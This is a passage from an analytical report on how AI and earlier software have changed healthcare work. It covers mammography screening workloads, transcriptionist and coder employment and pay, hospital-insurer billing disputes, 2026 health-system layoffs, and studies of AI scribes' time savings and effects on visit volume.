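Catching up created work for other staff. The Danish hospital calculated that 4,400 extra invitations a month would lead to about 120 more diagnostic examinations, 25 more operations and over 50 more outpatient appointments. Vejborg estimates that a diagnostic examination, which can include ultrasound and a biopsy, takes a radiologist as long as 30 to 50 screening readings. At a recall rate of 2.5%, examining the 25 women recalled out of every 1,000 screened takes as much time as 750 to 1,250 readings, compared with 2,000 for reading the screening images twice. Cutting readings by a third therefore saves only about a fifth to a quarter of the time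 radiologists spend on screening and its follow-up.

Andreas Lauritzen, who led the Danish evaluation, says of radiologists in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that AI "reallocates their time to more pressing tasks". That is plausible for a region that was still recruiting radiologists abroad in 2023. Gommers likewise told AJMC (2026) that the MASAI results do not support replacing staff and might shorten patients' waits. But none of these accounts compares the number of radiologists before and after AI was introduced, and all come from places with a shortage, so they show what programmes do with spare hours while other patients are waiting.

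More programmes will soon face the same choice. Many Swedish regions have started to use AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported in November that researchers would test it in a major trial in Britain. Some countries may also screen more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now also recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, which will add to radiologists' workload. Extending a programme from ages 50–69 to 45–74 would increase the number of women by about half, enough to keep total reading hours level after a cut like Denmark's. Health authorities would extend screening for medical reasons, but AI may make the extension possible.

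### Computer-aided detection in the United States

American radiologists had software for mammograms long before this, and it did not save them time. Computer-aided detection, available from 1998, marked spots on a mammogram that might be cancer. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the marks and decided whether any mattered. Medicare paid extra for use of the software from 2001 until 2018. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2013) found that the share of Medicare patients' screening mammograms read with it rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006.

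An earlier study by Fenton and colleagues (2007) had suggested that the spending brought little benefit. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven facilities, biopsies rose by about 20% and false alarms by about 30 for every 1,000 women without cancer, while the number of cancers found stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 women. By Vejborg's ratio, following up 30 extra false alarms would take a radiologist as long as reading 900 to 1,500 mammograms. American follow-up examinations are often simpler, but the software may still have nearly doubled the work.

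Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, and found no rise in false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to ignore most of the marks. They also found no benefit. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without the software, which Lehman and colleagues estimated cost more than $400 million a year. Philip Tchou and colleagues (2010) timed radiologists and found that checking the marks added 19% to reading time.

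The software was less accurate than today's AI, but the way clinics used it also ruled out any saving. In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there was no second reader to replace. Britain tested a similar product as a substitute for its second reader. In a trial of about 31,000 women, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with the software detected 198 of 227 cancers and two readers detected 199, but the single reader recalled slightly more women. The NHS kept two readers. Medicare paid American clinics to use the software alongside their only reader, and they bought it in large numbers.

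Current AI could save American radiologists much time only if it read some mammograms alone, as Katz proposes for New York's public hospitals. The Danish programme, where radiologists still read the mammograms that AI rated low-risk, gives an idea of what that would involve. Of the 79,270 women screened with AI up to the end of 2022, the software put 53,438 in the low-risk group. Radiologists recalled 215 of these women and found 14 cancers, roughly 2% of all the cancers the programme detected. In every case the abnormality was new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram, and the software could not compare the two.

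If American hospitals let similar software clear the mammograms it rates low-risk, radiologists would read about a third as many, and the number of screenings would have to triple to keep their reading hours the same. About three-quarters of American women aged 50 to 74 report having had a mammogram in the past two years. Even if every woman in that age group came every year, volume in the group would rise at most about 2.6-fold.

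## Medical transcriptionists and coders

Medical transcriptionists type up the reports that doctors dictate. Medical coders translate the finished records into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, which determine what insurers pay. Both jobs are done almost entirely on a computer, neither requires a licence, and software has been able to do part of each since the 1990s. Over the past 25 years, more than half of transcription jobs have disappeared, while the number of coding jobs has grown.

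### Employment and pay since 2000

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both groups in two ways. Its annual wage survey covers only employees, while its *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, which also publishes ten-year forecasts, includes the self-employed, who have always been common in transcription. The Bureau reported in *Medical transcriptionists* (2001) that close to 100,000 people held salaried transcription jobs in 1999 and that many others worked for themselves.

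The table combines survey and handbook counts. The survey figures come from the Bureau's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and later editions, such as *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. An asterisk marks handbook figures, the newest of which come from *Medical Transcriptionists* and *Medical Records Specialists*, both updated in August 2026.

| Year | Transcriptionists | Median pay | Records staff, including coders | Median pay |
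|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (records staff: 2001) | 97,330 | $25,270 | 142,170 | $23,530 |
| 2011 | 76,570 | $33,480 | 180,280 | $33,310 |
| 2016 | 54,070 | $35,720 | | |
| 2018 | | | 215,500* | $40,350 |
| 2021 | | | 180,570 | $46,660 |
| 2025 | 42,000* | $40,410 | 200,700* | $51,140 |
| 2035 (forecast) | 40,200* | | 216,300* | |

Transcriptionist employment fell 44% between 2000 and 2016, according to the survey. The handbook shows a 56% fall between 2010, when there were 95,100 jobs, and 2025.

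The Bureau of Labor Statistics has never counted coders separately, and it has changed which jobs the wider group includes. In *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* the category covered people who compiled and maintained patients' records. By May 2011 its definition mentioned the industry's coding system and excluded file clerks. For 2020 the Bureau published one combined figure, 318,010, for records specialists, radiation dosimetrists and various other technicians. The definition in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* includes medical coders but leaves out health information technologists and registrars, who were in the 2018 category. Most of the apparent loss of 35,000 jobs between 2018 and 2021 therefore probably comes from relabelling. The Bureau's previous forecast, of 13,800 more jobs, or 7.1%, between 2024 and 2034, implies that there were about 194,000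 jobs in 2024, so the group seems to have grown by around 3% in the most recent year.

Pay also diverged. The two groups earned almost the same in 2011, but by 2025 the median transcriptionist earned 21% less than the median records specialist. After inflation, transcriptionists' pay has fallen by about 15% since 2000, while records staff's has risen by about 20% since 2001. Part of the fall comes from the loss of better-paid hospital jobs. Hospitals pay transcriptionists a median of $46,750, compared with $33,280 at the contractors that supply typing services.

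The Bureau now expects transcription to shrink by only 4% by 2035 and records work to grow by 8%, but its record on transcription is poor. In the 2010 handbook it forecast 6% growth by 2020, and by 2016 the number of jobs had already fallen drastically. It had already predicted, in its handbook from around 2008, that speech recognition would spread from radiology and pathology to every specialty. Its mistake was probably assuming that transcriptionists would keep correcting what the software wrote.

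### Where the typing went

*Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001) describes transcriptionists typing with a headset on and a foot on a pedal that paused the recording. Early speech recognition did not make the work faster. In a randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic, David Mohr and colleagues (2003) had typists either work in the usual way or correct a draft written by software. Those who corrected drafts produced between 13% and 44% less than those who worked in the usual way.

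As speech recognition software improved, hospitals came to use it in two ways. In one, the software writes a draft and a transcriptionist corrects it against the recording. Each transcriptionist can finish more reports this way, and because the number of reports depends on the number of patients, fewer transcriptionists can do the work. In the other, the doctor sees the text on screen while dictating, then corrects and signs it without a transcriptionist.

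John Pezzullo and colleagues (2008) compared MRI reports that radiologists dictated to a transcription service with reports that they dictated to speech recognition software and corrected themselves. The radiologists took 50% longer with the software, although their reports were 24% shorter. About a third of the software reports still contained errors after the radiologists had signed them.

How much of the work moved to doctors depends on whether one counts hours or money. A rule of thumb in transcription is that an hour of speech takes about four hours to type. If a radiologist who used to dictate for an hour now spends an hour and a half, the extra half hour replaces four hours of typing, so seven-eighths of the work is gone. At today's pay, though, the typing would cost about $80 in wages, and the radiologist's half hour costs about $135. Pezzullo and colleagues likewise found that the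 software made each report more expensive once they counted the radiologists' time.

Hospitals bought it anyway, partly because doctors got reports sooner. I suspect another reason was that a hospital that pays its doctors by the relative value unit saves the whole transcription bill, while the doctor works the extra half-hour unpaid.

From the 1990s, American transcription companies sent some recordings to India, Pakistan and the Philippines, where typists could finish them overnight. In 2003 a typist in Karachi threatened to publish patients' records from the University of California, San Francisco, over unpaid wages. The hospital had not known that a chain of subcontractors was sending its dictation to Pakistan. The Bureau counts only jobs in the United States, so its figures do not distinguish jobs that moved abroad from jobs that disappeared, and there is no reliable estimate of either.

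Electronic records probably did the most damage. The share of hospitals with at least a basic system rose from under 10% in 2008 to over 80% in 2015, after Congress began to subsidise them. Doctors now typed or clicked their notes straight into the record, so there was no recording for anyone to transcribe. The timing and place of the job losses fit this explanation:

| Employer | 2011 | 2016 | 2025 |
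|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 29,200 | 15,460 | about 4,600 |
| Doctors' offices | 20,720 | 13,690 | about 16,400 |
| Business and support services | 14,840 | 12,890 | about 12,600 |

The 2011 and 2016 figures are from the wage survey, while the 2025 figures are shares of the handbook total, so small differences mean little. But the steep drop in hospitals is clear. The Bureau notes that transcriptionists in doctors' offices may also answer the phone and greet patients. They kept tasks the software could not do, which is Bessen's condition for demand to keep supporting employment.

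Adam Gaffney and colleagues (2022) estimated that American office-based doctors spent 125 million hours in 2019 writing up records outside office hours. The transcription jobs lost since 2010 would have supplied about 106 million hours a year if all had been full-time. The two numbers do not measure the same work, since doctors also click through billing requirements and orders that were never dictated, and many used to write notes by hand. Still, the lost jobs were not a pure saving, because doctors took over some of the typing. Clinics also hired medical scribes, mainly to sit in the room and relieve doctors of some of that work. A trade association estimated that there were about 20,000 scribes by 2014.

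The number of transcriptionist jobs fell by about 5% a year between 2010 and 2025, a decline that employers could have achieved with few layoffs. The Bureau expects 6,200 openings a year in an occupation of 42,000, all of them to replace people who leave, which implies turnover of about 15% a year. At that rate, employers as a group could have made the cuts by replacing only two of every three people who left, although a hospital that closed its whole transcription department would still have had to lay people off.

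### Why coding survived the same software

Hospitals had coding software almost as early. Computer-assisted coding scans the record for words that suggest a diagnosis and proposes codes for the coder to accept or reject. In a 2013 study at the Cleveland Clinic, coders who used it spent 22% less time on each inpatient record, with no loss of quality. A similar gain reduced jobs in transcription, but two other changes counteracted that effect in coding.

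On 1 October 2015 American healthcare replaced the ninth version of the International Classification of Diseases with the tenth, ICD-10. Diagnosis codes increased from about 14,000 to about 69,000, and hospital procedure codes from about 4,000 to about 72,000. For a broken wrist, coders now had to record which wrist it was, the type of fracture, and whether the visit was the first or a follow-up. Before the switch, Mary Stanfill and colleagues (2014) had coders code the same inpatient records under both systems, and coding in ICD-10 took 69% longer.

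Practice made up much of the difference. In a 2016 survey by the research foundation of the coders' professional association, respondents put the loss of productivity at about 14%, which means each record took 16% more time. Given the saving measured at the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital that adopted both the software and the new codes would spend about 9% less time on each record than it had with neither. A few years of growth in patient numbers would offset that saving.

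The other change was that more money came to depend on the codes. Since October 2007 Medicare has set its fixed payment for a hospital stay partly by how severely ill the patient is, as shown by the codes for complications and other illnesses. It pays roughly twice as much for a patient with heart failure and a major complication as for one with heart failure alone. If each missed complication a coder finds adds $5,000 to the payment, finding 13 or 14 a year covers the coder's salary and benefits.

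I think most of the difference in how technology affects the two jobs comes from the revenue that coders bring in. A typed report is worth the same to a hospital whoever types it, so the hospital will look for a cheaper way to get it typed. If software lets a coder check more records for missed complications, each coder becomes more valuable, and the hospital has a reason to keep them all or hire more.

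CMS estimated that within two years of the 2007 change, better documentation and coding had raised hospital payments by about 5%, even though patients were no sicker. Congress later told CMS to recover $11 billion, which it did by cutting rates for every hospital. Hospitals that had not improved their coding therefore lost money, which gave them another reason to hire coders.

The evidence is mixed on whether electronic records raised billing further. In 2012 the New York Times found that emergency department payments at the higher billing levels had risen 47% between 2006 and 2010 in hospitals that received the federal subsidy for electronic records and 32% in hospitals that did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2014) found that hospitals that had recently adopted electronic records increased their inpatient billing by about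 the same amount as similar hospitals that had not. Leila Agha (2014) found that health information technology raised billed charges by 1.3% at first and produced no savings within five years.

Findings by Kartik Ganju and colleagues may reconcile these results. Hospitals that adopted electronic ordering systems reported sicker patients, but the effect weakened once Medicare's contract auditors began work. The effect of electronic records on billing was therefore probably small, and it depended on whether auditors were checking.

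### Hospitals against insurers

Insurers check the diagnoses that hospitals bill for. Suppose a hospital's software finds a sign of malnutrition in a patient's record and the coder adds the diagnosis, which raises the bill. The insurer's software detects that the hospital now reports malnutrition more often than its neighbours and rejects the claim. A nurse at the hospital gathers test results and writes an appeal, and a nurse or doctor at the insurer reads it, all without any change in the patient's care.

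The Bureau's figures offer some evidence of this contest. Insurance companies employed 920 records technicians in 2011 and 3,540 records specialists in 2021, even though the later definition was narrower in some respects. In 2021 insurers paid these specialists an average of $64,170 a year, more than any other industry did. Some check hospitals' claims, and others look for diagnoses that raise the insurer's income, because Medicare pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton (2020) estimated that members of private Medicare plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare.

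Audits also prompt hospitals to buy technology. Maggie Shi (2024) found that during the Medicare audits of the early 2010s, hospitals under more aggressive auditors were more likely to install software that checks whether an admission is medically necessary. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29, mostly because hospitals admitted fewer patients whose need for admission was doubtful. Audits can therefore save the payer money even though they create paperwork for both sides.

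Data on denials come mainly from Kodiak Solutions, which sells billing software and analysis to hospitals. An initial denial is an insurer's first refusal to pay a claim, after which the hospital can correct the claim or appeal. A final denial is money the hospital has given up on collecting. Becker's Hospital Review's *Rising inpatient claim denials drained $1.2B in hospital revenue* reports that final denials rose from 1.71% of the value of inpatient claims in 2021 to 2.58% in 2023. They rose again in 2025, by more than 14%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025*.

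Most of the work comes from denials that insurers later reverse. *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025* (employercoverage, 2026) reports that insurers initially denied 21% of commercial inpatient claims in 2025 but finally denied only 3%. At those rates, staff on both sides would handle about 210 disputes per 1,000 claims, and about 30 would end with the insurer not paying. Kodiak's Matt Szaflarski thinks insurers use initial denials to slow payments. Insurers say many denials result from hospitals' mistakes, such as duplicate bills. Both can be true, and Kodiak's customers are on the hospitals' side of the argument.

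Automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to deny claims. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to deny over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost services. When a denial costs almost nothing, an insurer can challenge claims that were once too small to be worth a reviewer's time, and a hospital employee needs much longer to answer each challenge than the insurer spent making it. This resembles a Jevons paradox, except that billing work expands rather than care.

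Phillip Tseng and colleagues (2018) traced bills through a large academic health system that already had a modern electronic record. Billing for a primary care visit took 13 minutes of staff time and cost about $20, while billing for an operation with a hospital stay took 100 minutes and cost $215. In a 2022 survey of nearly 800 hospitals, 95% said they were spending more staff time getting insurers' approval in advance. The American Hospital Association reported this in *The Case for Automating to Resolve Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), a paper sponsored by a company that sells such automation.

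Billing disputes can also reduce care. Abe Dunn, Joshua Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) estimated that doctors lose 18% of their Medicaid revenue to billing problems, compared with 4.7% for Medicare and 2.4% for private insurance, and that they are less willing to accept Medicaid patients where these problems are worse. Software that made it easier to get Medicaid claims paid might therefore expand care by helping some patients find a doctor, though nobody has yet measured such an effect.

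### What AI coding does now

Older software suggested codes to a person. Autonomous coding software reads the record, assigns codes with a confidence score, and sends the bill without human review if the score is above a threshold the hospital sets. Coders handle the rest. The hospital can lower the threshold to automate more records, but more mistakes will get through. The software works best on radiology reports, pathology reports and simple emergency visits, because each record is short and uses few codes. A three-week hospital stay is harder to code because it can produce hundreds of pages, and the coder has to decide which of several illnesses was the main reason for admission.

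Vendors advertise that their software codes more than 90% of records on its own in the specialties that suit it. These figures come from selected customers, and no national count exists to compare them with. The share of coding hours saved is smaller than the share of records automated, because the records left for coders are the difficult ones, as are the slides that screeners still read after the switch to HPV testing.

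Research on the accuracy of language models at medical coding has dated quickly. Ali Soroush and colleagues (2024) tested models on giving the code for a written description without looking it up. The best, GPT-4, gave the exact ICD-10 diagnosis code only 34% of the time. Keith Kwan (2024) let a weaker model search the code list first, and it coded all 100 test conditions correctly, compared with six without the search. His conditions were single terms, which are much easier to code than a real record, but the result suggests that models' inability to memorise codes was never the real obstacle to using them. Models have also improved greatly since then. For comparison, a 2012 review of British studies by Elaine Burns and colleagues put the median accuracy of hospital coding by humans at 83%.

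Hospitals have published few figures on staffing, but Auburn Community Hospital, a 99-bed hospital in New York State, has reported some results from several years of using AI and automation in billing. Its coders' productivity rose by more than 40%, and its case-mix index, the average payment weight of its patients, rose by 4.6%. The higher index may be worth more to the hospital than the productivity gain, since it raises its Medicare payments. Auburn's report does not separate the effect of the software from that of other changes, and some of the 4.6% may reflect sicker patients. AI scribes may raise billing levels in a similar way, by recording more of each visit.

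If every American coder became 40% more productive, employment would fall. The Bureau bases its forecast of 216,300 records specialists in 2035 on an ageing population with more chronic illness, and says only that AI "may affect the demand for these workers". Dividing the forecast by 1.4 gives about 154,500, which is 23% fewer than in 2025. This calculation treats all records specialists as coders and assumes that the Bureau allowed for no gain from AI, so the real fall would be smaller. It also assumes that hospitals would not use the extra capacity to check more records or fight more denials, though judging by the past they would. Employers could cut even the full 46,000 jobs by not replacing people who leave, because the Bureau expects over 120,000 to leave the occupation during the decade.

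The labour market showed little sign of such a fall by 2025, and the category was still growing. Becker's Hospital Review's *25 fastest-growing jobs in the US* reports that healthcare reimbursement specialists, who pursue payment from insurers, ranked sixth on LinkedIn's 2026 list, which used job moves from January 2023 to July 2025. But median pay for records specialists rose 9.6% between May 2021 and May 2025, slightly less than for all occupations and about half as much as prices. That may mean employers no longer have to compete so hard for coders, but pay in many other office jobs fell behind in those years too.

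Other clerical work exposed to AI was already shrinking. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* covers 18 occupations that the Bureau regards as exposed to AI. Total employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment grew 0.8%. Customer service representatives had the largest losses. Medical secretaries and assistants were the exception, and employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6%. Growth in healthcare seems to have protected its clerks so far.

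### Rising losses despite automation

AI does not seem to be reducing the money hospitals lose to denials. LaPointe (2026), in *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle*, reports a Kodiak estimate that American hospitals wrote off $132 billion in 2025 for final denials and bad debt (bills that patients never paid). That was nearly 18% more than the year before, although hospitals had spent more on billing technology. Kodiak Solutions' *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* reports that losses from final denials at the 2,300 hospitals using its platform rose by about a quarter, from $38.6 billion to more than $48 billion.

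These totals do not show that the software failed, because nobody compared hospitals that automated more with hospitals that automated less, and losses might have been larger without it. Kodiak also found that cash flow improved in 2025. Szaflarski told Fierce Healthcare that insurers were paying "cleaner, simpler claims faster" while clinical denials kept rising. One would expect this pattern if hospitals and insurers had both automated the easy claims and assigned their staff to the hard ones.

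Better coding also cannot make patients pay. Insured patients owed 6.8% of their bills in 2024 and paid 45.1% of that share, leaving 3.7% of the total unpaid. In 2025 they owed 7.3% and paid 42.4% of it, leaving 4.2% unpaid. TechTarget's *Hospitals lost over $48B from claims denials, uncollected bills* reports that the median bad-debt rate rose from 1.1% to 1.3%. For a hospital with $1 billion in revenue, that increase is $2 million a year, or the pay and benefits of about 30 records specialists.

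### The layoffs of 2026

Several large health systems cut administrative jobs in 2026. UPMC, a Pennsylvania system that also sells insurance, planned to lay off 200 employees and cut 300 open positions (Halleman, 2026). Wellstar, which runs hospitals in Georgia, cut 761 jobs (Kuchno, 2026). Trinity Health, a Catholic system with 91 hospitals and 133,000 employees, planned to lay off 557 IT workers (Hughes, 2026).

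| System | Month | Jobs cut | Which jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC | June | About 200 people and 300 vacancies | Mostly neither clinical nor dealing with insurance members |
| Wellstar | July | 761, about 2% of the workforce | Mostly corporate and administrative |
| Trinity Health | September | 557, about 0.4% of the workforce | IT staff, no clinical roles |

Nearly all of these roughly 1,500 filled jobs were administrative or technical. There is little evidence that AI replaced the people who held them. Trinity said it was outsourcing the IT work because of financial pressure and increasingly complex technology. Someone will still do much of that work. UPMC's spokesperson said only that it "regularly assesses" its services, which is too vague to test. AI's role at Wellstar is unclear.

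Trinity's earlier cut is a better candidate for one caused by software. In January it eliminated 10.5% of its revenue-cycle jobs, which cover coding, billing and collecting payment. AI vendors sell products for this work. But Trinity was also short of money, and hospitals that need to save usually consider cutting staff who do not treat patients first. Attributing the cut to software would require knowing whether the remaining staff processed as many claims as before and whether any of the work went to a contractor.

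Financial pressure alone could explain cuts of this size. The consultancy Kaufman Hall estimates that nearly half of hospitals and health systems are losing money (LaPointe, 2026, *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge*). Extra federal subsidies for insurance bought on the public exchanges expired at the end of 2025, and hospitals soon saw more uninsured patients (Halleman, 2026, *Hospitals feel the pinch as more patients lose insurance*). As a result, HCA, the largest for-profit hospital company, lost about $950 million in pretax earnings in 2026 (Halleman, 2026, *HCA's bottom line suffers as ACA coverage losses mount*). Some of its patients also put off planned surgery, which leaves fewer records to code. Bad debt and charity care per day were 18% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier (Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, 2026, *The Hospital Bad Debt and Charity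 Care Crisis*).

Most of the cuts to Medicaid are still to come. Kodiak Solutions has modelled hospitals losing up to 70% of their operating income as enrolment falls, so hospitals probably made some of the 2026 layoffs in anticipation. Lost revenue also gives hospitals more reason to buy software that replaces clerks, so its effects may be hard to separate from those of AI in later layoffs too.

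A union coalition of nurses and other practitioners at UPMC objected that the work would not go away. Michelle Hart, a neonatal nurse practitioner, said that when UPMC cuts staff, "those duties often then fall on nurses". Hospitals' experience with transcription suggests this fear is reasonable, because cutting payroll in one department can add unpaid or unrecorded work in another.

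## AI scribes and the time they save

Electronic records gave many doctors a lot of typing, and AI scribes now do some of it. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), the Peterson Health Technology Institute expected scribes to become one of the fastest-adopted technologies in healthcare history. Several research teams have measured what clinicians do with the time scribes save.

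A scribe produces a note in four steps, which Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes in detail:

1. A phone or a microphone in the room records the conversation.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
3. A language model selects what belongs in a clinical note and arranges it in the usual order.
4. The clinician corrects the draft and signs it.

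Each step can lose or change details of the visit, so the clinician has to spend time checking the draft.

A scribe can save only the time clinicians spend writing, which is a minority of their time at the computer. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems. Before adopting a scribe, those who did so spent 7.4 hours in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, some of it during visits and some in the evening. Writing notes took 2.7 of those hours, and the rest went to work such as reading old records, answering patients' messages and following up test results.

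In simulated primary care visits, AI scribes cut the share of the visit spent writing from 36.3% to 11.2% but did not make visits significantly shorter, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* covers 169 consultations by nine specialists in Singapore, timed by observers. Documentation time fell by 15% and the doctors made more eye contact, but consultations lasted as long as before.

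A clinician who saves a few minutes can give the patient more attention, see another patient, write a fuller note that supports a higher bill, or go home earlier.

### Minutes and burnout in the randomised trials

Two randomised trials published in 2025 provide the best evidence on time saved. In a two-month trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes.

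UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for doctors with Nabla, an AI scribe. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, so Nabla saved about 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes in a day with 20 patients. Doctors used Nabla in fewer than a third of their visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was nearly 80 seconds in each.

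At the University of Wisconsin, all 66 clinicians in the trial received Abridge's scribe in three groups, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report that note-writing fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that work outside clinic hours fell by 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside clinic hours shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer clearly different from zero.

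| Product | Share of notes or visits where clinicians used it | Time on notes | Work exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla (UCLA) | 29.5% | 9.5% less than without a scribe | 0.23 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| DAX Copilot (UCLA) | 33.5% | No clear change | 0.32 points lower on the same scale |
| Abridge (Wisconsin) | 71% (median) | About 20 minutes less a day | Share with high exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% |

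The DAX result suggests that relief from burnout does not depend much on saving time. DAX saved its users no measurable time, yet they reported at least as much relief as Nabla's users. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-site study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the minutes saved were unlikely to explain all of the improvement in burnout that other studies had found. Doctors may find it less tiring to correct a note than to remember a conversation and write it up. They also knew whether they had a scribe when they filled in the surveys, and people who volunteer to try a new tool may be inclined to rate it well.

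Other evidence on burnout is weaker or mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout at six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study had no comparison group. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a Hawaii pilot, found no change in burnout. Clinicians in the pilot said they were saving hours a week, but the record system's logs showed savings of 13.6 minutes a day, so surveys of time saved are a poor substitute for logs.

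*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a July 2026 review, lists a third randomised trial, a crossover trial of two scribe tools that also found less burnout and less time spent on notes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pooled the research a month later, still rated the evidence for time savings as low-certainty.

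### Half a visit a week

Neither the UCLA nor the Wisconsin trial was designed to measure how many patients clinicians saw, so the evidence on volume comes from studies without random assignment. The largest is the five-site study by Rotenstein and colleagues. Between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of its clinicians got access to a scribe and 6,772 did not. The researchers compared changes in the two groups' weekly work over the same months.

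Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes (10%) writing notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. Their total time in the record fell by 13 minutes (3%), so they probably spent a little of the saved time on other computer work. Time in the record outside clinic hours fell by three minutes, which could easily be chance. Adopters saw 0.49 more patients a week than they would have otherwise, or about one extra patient a fortnight, an increase of 1.7% on a normal week of 28.2 visits.

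The average hides large differences. The groups in this table overlap.

| Adopters | Visits a week before | Extra visits a week | Increase | Writing time saved per eight scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28.2 | 0.49 | 1.7% | 16 minutes |
| Attending (senior) doctors | 27.9 | 0.24, could be chance | 0.9% | 13 minutes |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 30.7 | 1.94 | 6.3% | 28 minutes |
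| Primary care clinicians | 36.3 | 0.18, could be chance | 0.5% | 27 minutes |
| Those who used the scribe in at least half their visits | 30.2 | 1.02 | 3.4% | 27 minutes |

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were only 11% of adopters but accounted for nearly half of the extra visits when each group is weighted by its size. Attending doctors were 87% of adopters and had no clear increase in visits. Primary care clinicians saved as much time as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but hardly any of it went to extra visits. Evidently, the same time savings can lead to different amounts of extra care. Clinics book appointments in slots, often of 20 or 30 minutes, while a scribe frees scattered minutes, some of them after the last patient has left. A clinician with gaps in the schedule can add visits more easily than one whose day is already full.

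Clinicians at four of the five sites chose whether to adopt a scribe, and those who did were already seeing 7% more patients and spending more time in the record than their colleagues. The comparison adjusts for permanent differences like these, but not for a doctor who asked for a scribe because she was expanding her clinic. Before adjustment, visits fell by about 1.5 a week among adopters and 1.8 among the others, so the scribes seem to have slowed a decline.

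Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found a slightly larger effect among 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week than non-adopters, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 1.56. They also billed 1.81 more RVUs a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. The paper gives no baseline, but if these doctors were as busy as the attending doctors in the five-site study, 0.80 visits would be a 2.9% rise. UCSF was also one of the five sites, so the two results are not independent. There is less evidence from outside universities, but *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (2026), a pilot in a non-academic health system, also found a modest rise in RVUs.

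These figures allow a rough test of the hours condition. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters had been spending about 3.5 hours in the record outside appointments, for a total of about 11.5 working hours. Saving 13 minutes is a productivity gain of about 2%, and visits rose 1.7%. Volume therefore roughly kept up with productivity, and total hours stayed about the same, as the expansive view predicts. But the increase in visits could be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.9%, and a clinic with a waiting list can easily fill the time freed by a 2% gain. This is the best-measured current test of whether saved clinical time becomes more care, and so far it covers only a very small saving.

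Reducing burnout could matter more than adding visits. When a clinician quits, about 28 visits a week are lost, which is the number that 58 clinicians together add by using scribes. If scribes kept one in 58 users from leaving, they would preserve as much care as they create by saving time. In interviews with ten of the Wisconsin participants, nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software. None of these studies followed clinicians long enough to see whether fewer of them left.

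### Higher bills for the same visit

American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, depending on how complicated the patient's problems are or how long the visit takes. In 2025 Medicare paid about $90 for a returning patient at level 3 and about $125 at level 4. A doctor who adjusts treatment for a patient's diabetes and high blood pressure but writes down only the diabetes may be able to justify only level 3. If a scribe records both conditions, the doctor can justify level 4 for the same care.

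Independent studies find small effects on billing per visit. At UCSF, adopters of AI scribes billed 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs) per visit, worth about $1.30. Over 28 visits a week, that would add 1.1 RVUs, more than half of the total weekly gain of 1.81, although the margin of error runs from a third of the gain to all of it. In the five-site study, adopters brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare's rates. Two more visits a month would bring in about that much, so the study gives little evidence of higher billing per visit.

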